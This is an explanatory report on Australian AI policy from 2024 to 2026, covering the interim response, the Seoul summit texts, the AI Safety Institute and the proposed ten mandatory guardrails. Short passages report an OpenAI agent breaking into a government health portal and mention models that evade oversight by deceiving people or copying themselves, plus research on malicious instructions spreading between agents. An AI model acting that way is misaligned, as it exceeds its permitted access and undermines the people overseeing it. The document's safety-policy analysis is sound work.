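# Australian AI policy in 2024: the interim response, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and the proposed mandatory guardrails

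## What did the government decide in January 2024, and what did it agree to in Seoul?

The main question in Australian AI policy in 2024 was whether companies that build or use artificial intelligence should have to meet safety rules before anyone is harmed, or whether the general law and voluntary standards were enough. Anthony Albanese's Labor government leaned towards binding rules in January and signed international texts on AI safety in Seoul in May. Parliament passed a law on sexual deepfakes in August. In September the government published a voluntary standard and proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which were duties to test AI systems, be open about them and be accountable for them. A Senate committee called for a dedicated AI Act in November. The ten guardrails were still not law by December 2026.

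### Before the interim response

Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which the government published in 2019, were voluntary, but privacy, consumer and discrimination law applied whether a person or a program made a decision. Sector rules also covered some AI in medical devices, cars, aircraft and financial services. Most of the general laws, though, give people a remedy after harm occurs and do not require a company to show beforehand that its system is safe.

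In these documents, a developer is a person or organisation that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. A company that trains a chatbot model is a developer, and a bank that offers the chatbot to its customers is a deployer. If the bank retrains the model on its own records, it is both. A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use or adapt for many purposes, directly or inside other systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Preventative (ex ante) regulation means rules that a company must meet before it releases a product, as opposed to remedies after harm.

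The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) sought comment on a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, from 1 June to 4 August 2023. It received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. The Australian Government published a summary of the feedback and its reply on 17 January 2024 in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024).

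Almost all the submissions asked the government to act on AI harms, and they broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies were not enough for systems that could cause harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or regulatory guidance, while consumer and academic groups more often wanted new laws or a dedicated AI Act, like those the European Union, Canada and Korea were then pursuing.

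Submissions named at least ten existing legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying, which supports the case for amending them. It was uncertain, for example, whether someone who makes a deepfake can be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct under consumer law, or what remedy artists have when a developer trains a model on their copyright work. A number of submissions, however, argued that the lack of preventative rules was itself letting high-risk applications spread, and that Australia relied too heavily on laws that apply after the fact. Some wanted licences for high-risk development, or bans on social scoring, behavioural manipulation and large-scale real-time facial recognition.

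There was consensus on a risk-based approach, in which duties increase with the danger of the use. But some submissions objected that nobody can reliably predict and quantify the risks, that a company assessing itself will tend to underestimate them, and that a general-purpose frontier model has no single use to rate. The later proposals would face the same problems.

### The reasoning, and how firm it was

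The government began its reply by conceding that many uses of AI, such as monitoring biodiversity and automating a firm's internal processes, need no regulatory response. It then argued that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", because AI lets people act and decide at a speed and scale not possible before. It also said more work was needed on remedies after harm occurs.

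The government's next concern was that harm in high-risk settings can be difficult or impossible to undo, which makes a later remedy a poor substitute for prevention. It concluded that it should consider mandatory safeguards for those who develop or deploy AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings", while letting low-risk uses continue "largely unimpeded". It left the definition of high risk for later.

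The weakest part of this argument is the claim about existing law. The government based it mainly on the submissions and did not set out a statute-by-statute review of its own. The document is also inconsistent. Early on, officials wrote that the current framework "likely" falls short, but they dropped "likely" in the list of conclusions. One passage gives the immediate focus as *what* mandatory safeguards are appropriate, while another gives it as *whether* they are appropriate at all. The minister responsible, Ed Husic, kept to the softer reading when he announced the response in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, saying the government was "now considering mandatory guardrails". The government therefore decided in January 2024 to consult on binding rules, and was visibly inclined towards having them.

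The government left open whether it would amend existing laws or write a new dedicated framework, a question that had divided industry from consumer and academic groups. It recognised a need to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models, and noted that models developed overseas can end up in Australian applications, but it proposed no rule for them. The possible duties it listed included testing by independent experts before and after release, public reporting on the data behind a model, and a named role responsible for AI safety. Husic added possible forms of certification.

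The government also cited reforms already in progress to privacy, online safety and misinformation laws, and $75.7 million for AI in the 2023–24 budget. The largest share, $34.5 million, went to graduate training programs.

### What became of the immediate actions

While it considered binding rules, the government promised to start three things straight away.

The first was a voluntary AI Safety Standard. Businesses had complained that the many existing principles and frameworks were hard to navigate, so the government asked the National AI Centre, which helps Australian firms adopt AI, to combine them into one practical guide. The centre published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024.

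Second, the government committed to working with industry to examine the merits of voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material. This produced no separate scheme in 2024, but the idea reappeared in September in one of the ten guardrails, which asks organisations to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output.

The third was an expert advisory body, which the department set up within weeks.

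The department's September 2024 proposals paper on mandatory guardrails refers to four immediate actions. The extra one is most likely the consultation on the guardrails. The government lists that consultation as an action in the body of the interim response, directly before the standard and the labelling work, but the summary treats it as a longer task that the other three actions would accompany.

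The expert body, the temporary AI Expert Group, first met on 2 February 2024, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave it until 30 June. Its terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency quoted in *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), limited it to advising the department on options for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings. These guardrails would cover testing, transparency and accountability, the same headings as in the interim response.

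Husic appointed 12 members with backgrounds in law, ethics and technology to the AI expert group. They included Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, according to ProcessOnline's *Government announces AI expert group* (2024). The Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group* announced the appointment of Simpson-Young, who ran the institute, a research organisation. Opposition politicians called the group a "missed opportunity", Cyber Daily reported in *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024). Many submissions had asked for a permanent advisory body, and the government had said only that it might consider one in future. The group's term ended about two months before the proposals paper came out.

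### The Seoul texts

Before the interim response, in November 2023, Australia, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. They agreed that keeping frontier AI safe needs international cooperation, and they commissioned a shared scientific report on its capabilities and risks. Australia also agreed with other governments and companies to test next-generation models for national security, safety and societal risks. In January 2024 the government promised to carry these commitments forward. Fox joined the panel overseeing the report, and Liming Zhu, also of CSIRO, represented Australia on it for the 2026 edition, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

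The follow-up summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Companies attended as well as governments, among them Samsung Electronics, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, The Asia Business Daily reported. Australia put its name to all three texts, which appear in full in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024):

| Text | Who agreed to it | Main substance |
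|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support for AI safety institutes "and/or other relevant institutions", and for risk-based policy |
| Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | The same leaders | Cooperation on the science of AI safety, and an ambition to form an international network |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Frameworks for frontier risks, and work on thresholds for severe risk |

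The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed none of the three.

The Ministerial Statement covers regulation in the most detail. Ministers recognised that it was their role to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models available in their countries. They named two kinds of severe risk: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in France.

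The Seoul agreements committed Australia to little. Their verbs throughout are "affirm", "support", "intend" and "plan", and the list of cooperative steps in the Statement of Intent opens with "may include". One of the more concrete passages concerns outside evaluation of frontier models, but ministers limited it to models developed in their own jurisdictions, and the Australian government had observed in January that frontier AI was not being developed in Australia. The agreements did apply to Australia in recognising that it needed some framework for foreign models on sale there, which the interim response lacked.

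### An institute, eighteen months later

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain, the United States and Japan already had one when their leaders signed in Seoul, but Australia did not. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced after the summit that Australia would still join the international network of institutes, with the department coordinating.

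Critics wanted an actual AI safety institute. Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group, called the eventual institute "long-awaited" and, in *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), traced the calls for one back to 2023. The government gave way on 25 November 2025, when Tim Ayres, who had succeeded Husic as minister, said it would fund an institute inside the department (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). The assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said at the same press conference that Australia had committed at Seoul to establish one.

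That overstates the Seoul texts. The leaders supported efforts to create institutes or other relevant institutions, but no clause requires a signatory to found one. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university centre that welcomed the announcement, more accurately described the 2024 commitment as a commitment to join the network.

Charlton also argued that day that the pace of AI was a reason to prefer expertise to rules. Any rules made then, in late 2025, would "unquestionably be out of date in six months or twelve months' time", he said, whereas an institute could keep learning. This is in tension with the interim response of January 2024, in which the government treated the pace of AI as a reason to consider preventative rules.

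The government set aside a modest $29.8 million for the institute over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to ministerial briefs in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). The institute is a branch of the department with four teams: one tracks emerging risks, one tests models, one advises agencies, and one handles relations with regulators and follows up on what they do. Officials expected it to be operational from April 2026.

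Kate Conroy, a philosopher who also leads responsible AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, became head of Australia's AI Safety Institute, Daily Nous reported in *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*. The fullest public account of the institute's work is Charlton's July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*. Charlton said that Paul Salmon was joining that month to lead its safety science research and that the team included people who had worked at the UK's institute and at Google DeepMind, but gave no headcount. Australia had signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May to share testing methods and expertise.

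Charlton also said that Australia's AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but did not name a model or a result. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute to study what goes wrong when many AI agents interact, including how a malicious instruction to one agent can spread through a network. It is also working with CSIRO on how people can oversee and verify very capable systems, and Charlton expected results from that project later in 2026. The institute also reports memorandums of understanding with frontier labs, and Australia has taken part in joint international tests of how models perform across languages and whether agents leak data or assist fraud.

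Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, doubted that the budget was enough for the task. Weatherall (2026) wrote in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* that Britain allocated about A$460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review, roughly fifteen times the Australian total. Singapore, which has a much smaller economy, spends around A$11 million a year, compared with an Australian average of about A$7.5 million.

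The institute is limited by its powers as well as its funding. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported in November 2025 that the institute would ensure AI companies comply with Australian laws. But three months later officials told ministers that it "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers. So it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or report an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced plans for a new regulator with legislated standards for frontier companies, including rapid notice of incidents and financial penalties, according to The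 New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

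## Which AI systems would the mandatory guardrails have covered, and under which law?

The interim response left open which uses of AI were high-risk and whether the government should amend existing laws or write a new one. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' September proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), addressed both questions. It proposed requiring organisations to meet the ten guardrails if they built or used AI for a high-risk purpose. They would also have to meet them for general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee everything such a model will do.

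The public could comment from 5 September to 4 October 2024. The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a briefing from the law firm MinterEllison (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

### Judging a system by its use

To decide whether a use of AI is high-risk, the department proposed that an organisation consider six principles:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law, and Australia's international human rights obligations
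- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to Australia's economy, society, environment or rule of law
- (f) how severe and how extensive the harms in (a) to (e) would be.

Principle (a) refers to international obligations because Australia has no federal charter of rights, and its federal human rights statutes mostly concern discrimination by age, disability, race or sex. Officials illustrated (b) with an AI-driven device that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, leaving their low oxygen undertreated. Principle (c) follows EU data protection law and covers access to things like housing and finance. Principle (d) is meant to protect First Nations people and other marginalised groups,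 and (e) extends to election deepfakes, mass scams and badly designed automated environmental approvals.

Most classifications would depend on principle (f), since much ordinary software carries some small risk under (a) to (e). Under (f), an organisation would assess who and how many people might be harmed, how severe and how likely the harm would be, and how well any safeguards work. Including safeguards in the assessment is awkward, because a company could argue that its own precautions bring a system below high risk, and so avoid the rules that would have made those precautions compulsory.

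The department set no score or cut-off. Organisations would weigh the six principles as a whole, and would do it themselves.

Officials applied the principles to some borderline cases. A service that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can cost people work and discriminate against certain groups. A rostering system could be high-risk if, for example, it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that pre-fills payroll information from attendance data is unlikely to be high-risk. The risk of facial recognition depends on how the result is used. Deciding who can get a government service is riskier than unlocking your own phone.

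The EU's AI Act and Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, contain lists of high-risk uses instead. Going by the department's summary of the two lists, its cases would probably come out like this:

| Use | Six principles | EU list | Canada's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning CVs to judge applicants | High-risk | Listed | Listed |
| Automated rostering | Could be high-risk | Listed if it allocates tasks by behaviour or personal traits | Unclear, as rostering is not named |
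| Pre-filling payroll data | Unlikely to be high-risk | Not listed | Unclear, as the bill names decisions on pay |
| Unlocking a phone by face | Not necessarily high-risk | Excluded | Excluded if the user consents |
| Identifying shoppers by face | Depends on the use of the result | Listed | Listed |

The lists also differ from each other. The EU's includes critical infrastructure, education and border control, which Canada's did not, while Canada's included the moderation and ranking of online content.

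### Principles or a list?

The UTS Human Technology Institute made the fullest case for defining high-risk AI by principles rather than a list. One of its directors, Edward Santow, had sat on the AI Expert Group and was an author of the submission. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gives two hypothetical examples of how a list could fail. If a list made all AI in health care high-risk, a hospital would carry heavy duties for a harmless tool that manages stationery. A list that treated shops as low-risk places would miss a supermarket system that matches customers' faces to social media profiles to record their shopping without permission.

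These examples are a stronger objection to a crude list than to the EU's, which names functions as well as settings. The EU's list therefore covers biometric identification wherever it happens, and the EU law has exceptions for narrow procedural tasks. The institute replied that exceptions remove a list's only major attraction, its simplicity. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), from the government's independent economic adviser, added that an incomplete or outdated list gives false certainty.

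The argument for a list is that people can tell in advance whether the law applies to them. The think tank Per Capita asked for one for this reason in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* did not ask for a list, but it contains the best evidence for one. Bank officials could not tell from the six principles whether a machine-learning model would be high-risk if it supplied one forecast among many inputs to a policy decision. A small company would probably struggle to apply the principles too.

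The two methods can be combined, and both the institute and the Commission came close to saying so. Farthing and colleagues would weigh use in a listed setting, such as policing or employment, alongside other signs of high risk. The Productivity Commission accepted lists of examples as guidance, provided regulators kept them current. The institute also wanted an independent authority to review a company's assessment of its own system when the company asked, and wanted this review to be compulsory in some contexts. Only compulsory review would meet the objection from the 2023 consultation that companies will underestimate their own risks, because a company that has done so has little reason to ask for a review.

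The Commission argued instead that regulators should compare AI with what would happen without it, for example by judging a self-driving car against a competent human driver rather than a world with no road deaths. The institute also wanted the assessment to include benefits, whereas the department's six principles cover only harms. This criticism is fair, but it would matter more if the proposal had banned high-risk systems. The proposal would have imposed duties such as testing, which is how a company would show that its car drives better than a person.

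Ai Group, an employers' association, objected to sorting AI into just two classes. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) recommended a scale closer to Australia's fire danger ratings, which have several levels. More levels would match the duties more closely to the risk, but would also create more boundaries to argue about.

The proposal would have treated defence and national security separately, as the EU and the United States do. Farthing and colleagues opposed a blanket exemption and proposed that agencies apply to an independent body for exemptions case by case, much as police apply for a warrant. The department also asked whether the government should ban some uses, but proposed no bans.

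### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

Some submissions had pointed out in 2023 that a test based on use does not suit a large language model, which can screen job applicants, write code or produce propaganda. The department argued that it may be too late to prevent a particular harm from such a model by the time anyone can foresee it. It therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models.

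The proposal left open which general-purpose models the guardrails would cover. An earlier passage limits the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but the consultation questions include whether the guardrails should apply to every general-purpose model. Officials had three foreign examples to consider. Canada's bill proposed duties for all general-purpose models. The EU puts basic duties on all of them and further duties on those that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across its market. President Biden's 2023 executive order only required developers to report on models above a certain size.

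The department asked whether to use a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the threshold applies to the total number performed while training a model. The department wrote "FLOPS", which its glossary defines as operations per second, a measure of computer speed. But no computer comes near 10^25 operations per second, so the figure makes sense only as a total.

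For a language model, a common estimate of the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The model would be over the lower threshold and well under the higher one.

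The choice therefore mattered a great deal:

- Covering all general-purpose models would take in everything from the frontier down to small models that run on a phone.
- A threshold of 10^25, the figure at which EU law presumes systemic risk, would have covered the largest models of a handful of companies in 2024.
- A threshold of 10^26, the main reporting figure in Biden's order, would have covered few if any models then on sale. It was aimed at the next generation.

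A computing-power threshold is easy to apply because a developer can work out the number before training starts. The department wrote that computing power can be a significant predictor of risk, but it doesn't measure danger directly. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold, while growing budgets put an increasing number of ordinary models above it. The department also suggested judging each model against the six principles or taking advice from a scientific panel. Both would be slower and harder to predict, but they would take into account what the model can do.

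A high threshold would have made a large difference to Australian firms. Frontier developers are foreign, so it would have put nearly all developer duties for general-purpose models on overseas companies. Without a threshold, a local start-up that adapted a small open model might have counted as the developer of a general-purpose model. The department had not decided how much a deployer would have to adapt a model to become a developer, and asked for views.

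The Reserve Bank found a more basic problem with the definition, which depends on distinguishing a model that people can adapt from a narrow one that they would have to redesign. The bank gave the example of a simple statistical model that classifies flowers. Someone could rework it to classify trees, but it is unclear whether that is adapting or redesigning. On a literal reading, the flower classifier is general-purpose and so subject to the guardrails. This was a good objection to the drafting, but not to regulating large models, because even a very low compute threshold would exclude the flower classifier. Ai Group made a similar point about models that many industries use for one limited job. It thought it understandable to include general-purpose models, but asked for clearer indicators of when one is high-risk.

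The Productivity Commission rejected the idea itself. It thought that rules based on hypothetical harms would either miss the real ones or cost more than they saved, and that the government should wait for actual risks to emerge. The department could reply by citing the interim version of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, which it quoted on the difficulty of filling regulatory gaps later in such a fast-moving market. The Commission also wanted Australia to follow international rules rather than invent its own, which is hard to reconcile with waiting, because the EU had already legislated for every general-purpose model.

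### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department set out three legal options. To see how they differ, suppose a foreign developer sells a CV scanner to an Australian employer.

The first option was to amend existing sector laws. Each agency would review its own statutes and add guardrails where they were missing, so the scanner might come under new duties in employment or discrimination law. The department thought this approach would use laws that businesses and regulators already know, cause little duplication for firms that work in one sector, let agencies deal with harms in context, and let the government learn as it went. But agencies might write inconsistent guardrails, or lack the money or skill to write them at all. They could require checks before release only where existing law allows them, as the law on medicines and medical devices does. Many Australian laws also bind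 the business that uses a technology, not the one that makes it, so the employer would have duties but the developer might not. Officials thought this option could be slower than a single reform and might need parts of the other two options to work.

The second option was framework legislation. One Act would define high-risk AI and the guardrails, but its provisions would have no force until another law referred to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. The Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 already works this way, providing standard investigation and enforcement powers that other Acts can adopt. Employers and developers would at least face the same definitions in every sector, and Australian terms could match those used abroad. The department credited this option with covering gaps, but then conceded that it "retains gaps across regimes".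 The concession is more accurate, because if no existing law reaches the developer of the CV scanner, a shared definition does not change that. Agencies would also have to coordinate their amendments, which takes time.

The third option was a new AI Act with duties enforceable in their own right, under an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Such an Act could bind the scanner's developer directly, before the sale. The department expected it to bring consistent definitions and enforcement, a closer fit with the EU and Canada, and a regulator that would build expertise and share it. The drawbacks were possible duplication of existing law, more coordination between regulators, and the time and money to set up the regulator. To limit duplication, officials suggested following Canada's bill, which left out AI in medical devices because other law covered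 it. Where a sector law was at least as strict, that law would prevail.

The department did not say which option it preferred. But according to its analysis, only an AI Act would impose duties on developers across the whole economy before they release their systems. The Senate committee preferred this option in November.

### How the submissions divided

In *Time-Consuming and Costly*, published in *The Sydney Morning Herald*, Swan (2024) reported that Husic described overwhelming support for regulating high-risk AI but disagreement about how to do it. Human rights bodies, media companies and many academic institutions wanted an AI Act, while technology companies and the four big banks did not. McGuire, in *The Australian Financial Review*, named National Australia Bank, Amazon and Atlassian among the companies that wanted the government to target specific high-risk uses and avoid broad new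 laws.

The Australian Academy of Science supported an Act in its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), as did the consumer group CHOICE, which also wanted a separate AI Commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), written by thirteen academics for the ADM+S research centre on automated decision-making, agreed with the government's premise that neither current law nor its enforcement was fit for purpose.

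Four submissions show how far the disagreement cut across the usual camps:

| Submission | High-risk uses | General-purpose models | Legal option | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthing and colleagues | Principles, grounded in human rights | No settled view | Framework law or AI Act | Guidance and targeted support |
| Productivity Commission | Principles, with AI compared to the alternative | No pre-emptive rules | Sector laws or framework law | Guidance, and international rules |
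| Ai Group | Principles, with graded risk | Clearer indicators | Blend of sector laws and framework law | Grants, simpler reporting, a phased start |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Narrower and clearer principles | A sharper definition | No preference | No proposal |

The Productivity Commission argued that nobody would know what an AI Act meant until courts had interpreted it, whereas courts have already interpreted existing laws. It blamed regulators' patchy response on a lack of resources, which governments can fix. More money would help, but it would not give regulators powers that their statutes lack. To add those powers, Parliament would have to amend one Act after another, and each amendment would be as untested in court as a new AI Act.

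The Technology Council of Australia, an industry body, told the government that a single AI regulator would be costly and slow to set up, and would concentrate expertise in one place. The cost is real, but the objection about expertise is weaker because the department expected the new regulator to share what it learned, and some existing regulators have little expertise to lose.

The Law Council of Australia was more cautious. Its *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024) favoured mandatory guardrails across the whole supply chain, but not a comprehensive AI Act "at this early stage". The Council saw merit in limiting AI-specific law to high-risk and general-purpose uses until there was more evidence. This caution is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but the supply chain begins with the developer, and an AI Act was the option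 most likely to reach developers. A short Act confined to those two categories would have met most of the Council's concern, and is close to what the department had described.

Ai Group worried most about small firms. It expected them to spend research money on consultants or compliance staff and fall behind larger rivals. It also objected that a duty to keep monitoring a system after sale would tie developers to their customers for longer than usual, which could keep small developers out of the market. Farthing and colleagues compared developers to car makers, who must act on safety faults after a car has left the factory, but accepted that a developer sees less once customers are running the system. A biased CV scanner also harms applicants just as much if a small company built it, which is a reason to help small firms comply rather than exempt them. Ai Group itself asked for help and simpler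 procedures, and the department had already suggested letting small firms keep less detailed records, as EU law does.

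## What did the ten guardrails ask of organisations?

The government published its ten guardrails as advice in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) and as proposed law in the department's proposals paper. The first nine guardrails have the same headings in both documents, but the tenth differs. The table shows how the proposals paper would have split the legal duties between developers and deployers. The last row gives the Voluntary Standard's tenth guardrail.

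| No. | Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish an accountability process | Assign roles, plan for compliance, document staff training | Say who oversees the system in use |
| 2 | Manage risks | Assess and reduce risks before release | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of its own use |
| 3 | Govern data and protect systems | Check, record and secure training and test data | Do the same for any data it adds |
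| 4 | Test and monitor | Test before release, refine afterwards | Watch for new risks in use |
| 5 | Keep human oversight | Build in ways to understand the system and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6 | Tell people about AI | Make it possible to label output, where technically feasible | Tell people, and label output |
| 7 | Let people challenge outcomes | No duty | Run a complaints process |
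| 8 | Share information along the supply chain | Explain abilities, limits and risks | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9 | Keep records | Document design, data and testing | Document deployment and use |
| 10 (proposed law) | Assess conformity | Assess before release | Possibly reassess after retraining |
| 10 (Voluntary Standard) | Engage stakeholders | Whatever the deployer's contract requires | Consult affected groups, check for bias and barriers to access |

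The department expected organisations to fit the guardrails into their existing processes where they could. A large company with risk and privacy teams would already have done much of what guardrails 1 to 3 required, although it would also have had to disclose its data sources under guardrail 3. Guardrails 4 to 8 would have required more changes to how it worked.

### Testing and monitoring

Under guardrail 4, the developer of a high-risk system would have had to test it before sale against specific, measurable criteria. For facial recognition, these would include its accuracy for different social groups. The department set no pass mark, because the right measure depends on the use, and pointed to technical standards for testing methods. After release, deployers would watch for new risks and developers would use the deployers' feedback to refine the system, because it can become less accurate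 as conditions move away from those in its training data.

Under the Voluntary Standard, an organisation writes its acceptance criteria before testing, links each one to a possible harm and justifies the threshold. It tests the system on data that the developer did not use for training. The person accountable for the system then decides whether to release it. If the risk is high enough to need regular audits, someone outside the development team leads the audits.

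One of the Standard's fictional examples is a factory whose cameras look for hazards such as spills. The company requires the system to detect more than 90% of hazards, with fewer than 30% of its alarms false. Early tests produce too many false alarms, so the developers retrain the system. Once installed, it reduces accidents, but it later misses hazards around new machinery and there are several near misses. Workers report them, and the developers retrain it again. Testing before release could not have caught that problem because the machinery was not there yet. Much also depends on the company's choice of threshold, since a system that missed nearly one hazard in ten would pass.

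### Oversight, disclosure and complaints

Guardrail 5 would have required that people be able to understand a high-risk system, supervise it and step in. The department accepted that a person cannot always check each output as it appears, and that trying to do so can make a system less reliable. In such cases the developer would design the system so that someone could review its output later and reverse a decision. Later review is reasonable for a rejected job application but of little use once a machine has injured someone, so for physical systems most of the protection would have to come from testing.

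Guardrail 6 contained three duties:

- Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them that affects their health, safety or human rights.
- Tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system.
- Apply "best efforts" to ensure that AI-generated text, images, audio and video can be detected as artificial.

The department chose "best efforts" because the technology was unfinished. Even the best methods of watermarking, which embeds a hidden marker that software can detect, had technical drawbacks. Each organisation would use the available method it judged best, with reference to relevant standards. Officials described one such standard, from an industry coalition called C2PA, which attaches a record to a file of how it was made, including any use of AI. If someone removes the record, an invisible watermark can link the file back to it.

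Companies largely judge for themselves whether they have met the duty, so a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. But a strict duty would have been impossible to meet in 2024, so the softer wording was sensible. The larger weakness is that labels depend on cooperation, and a fraudster can choose a tool that doesn't add them.

The EU's rules and Canada's bill applied the duties to disclose direct interaction with AI and AI-generated content to low-risk systems as well. Australia's proposal was narrower, so a business with a low-risk chatbot might not have had to tell customers they were talking to AI.

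Guardrail 7 applied only to deployers, who would have had to set up an internal complaints process, make someone responsible for intervening, and give people enough information to make a meaningful challenge. In the CV scanner example, a rejected applicant may not know that software scored the application. The deployer would have had to tell them under guardrail 6 and give them a way to complain under guardrail 7. The department did not propose a deadline for replies or a right to a fresh decision, so an applicant whose complaint was ignored or rejected would still have had to rely on existing law.

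### The supply chain and general-purpose models

The employer that buys the scanner cannot see how the developer trained it. Guardrail 8 would have required the developer to describe its data sources, the design choices that affect performance, and the system's abilities, limits and risks. The developer could still protect trade secrets. The employer would report harmful incidents and significant failures to the developer, who could fix the underlying problems for every customer.

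Those reports would have gone to the developer, not the government. EU law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to a public office. None of the ten guardrails required this, so they would not have made OpenAI tell the government when its agent broke into a portal in 2026.

Developers of general-purpose models would have had extra duties. They would have had to manage risks across all their customers' foreseeable uses of a model, whereas a deployer would assess only its own use. They would also have had to carry out adversarial testing to find dangerous capabilities, including emergent ones, which nobody designed. In this kind of testing, testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers would also have had to evaluate the training data and the model's architecture and weights (the numbers it learns in training).

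Guardrail 9 added a duty to tell the government about training runs for any large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities". This was poorly drafted, because a developer often cannot know what capabilities will emerge until it has trained the model. A computing-power threshold would have solved that problem, but the department set none for this duty. It also did not say what a company would have to disclose, when, or whether training abroad counted. The last omission matters most, since frontier developers train their models overseas.

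### Records and conformity assessment

Guardrail 10 of the proposed law was meant to show that an organisation had followed the other nine. Before a high-risk system went on the market, its developer, an outside assessor, or a government body or regulator would assess whether it met the guardrails. The department thought the choice of assessor might differ in the short and long term, depending on how many organisations had the expertise.

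The assessor would work from the accountability process in guardrail 1 and the records in guardrail 9. These records would include:

- a description of the system, its abilities and its limits
- the design specifications, test methods and test results
- the datasets and where they came from
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the risks found and what the organisation did about them.

The organisation would then receive a certificate that it could show the public. Authorities could ask for the same records at any time to check compliance.

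Organisations would repeat the assessment periodically, though the department gave no interval. They would also need a new assessment if a deployer retrained the system or if other changes significantly affected compliance. For example, if the employer retrained its CV scanner on ten years of its own hiring decisions, and its managers had favoured men, the scanner could learn to do so too. The certificate from the earlier assessment would then describe a different system. The main text of the proposals paper says that a new assessment "will be required" in such cases, but the table at the back says only that one "may be required". The difference could be expensive for companies that update their systems every few weeks.

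Self-assessment would have been the cheapest option but the least convincing, because the same company would write the records, check them and advertise the result. An outside assessor could notice a missing test, but would have to run it to learn the result. The proposal did not specify whether assessors would do their own testing.

### The Voluntary Standard in use

The Voluntary Standard applied to every organisation and every level of risk, from software that suggests when to reorder stock to software that decides who gets a loan. It created no new legal duties, although it used the word "must" throughout. The National AI Centre wrote the first version mainly for deployers, because most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers and they most needed guidance. The Centre left detailed advice for developers to the next version.

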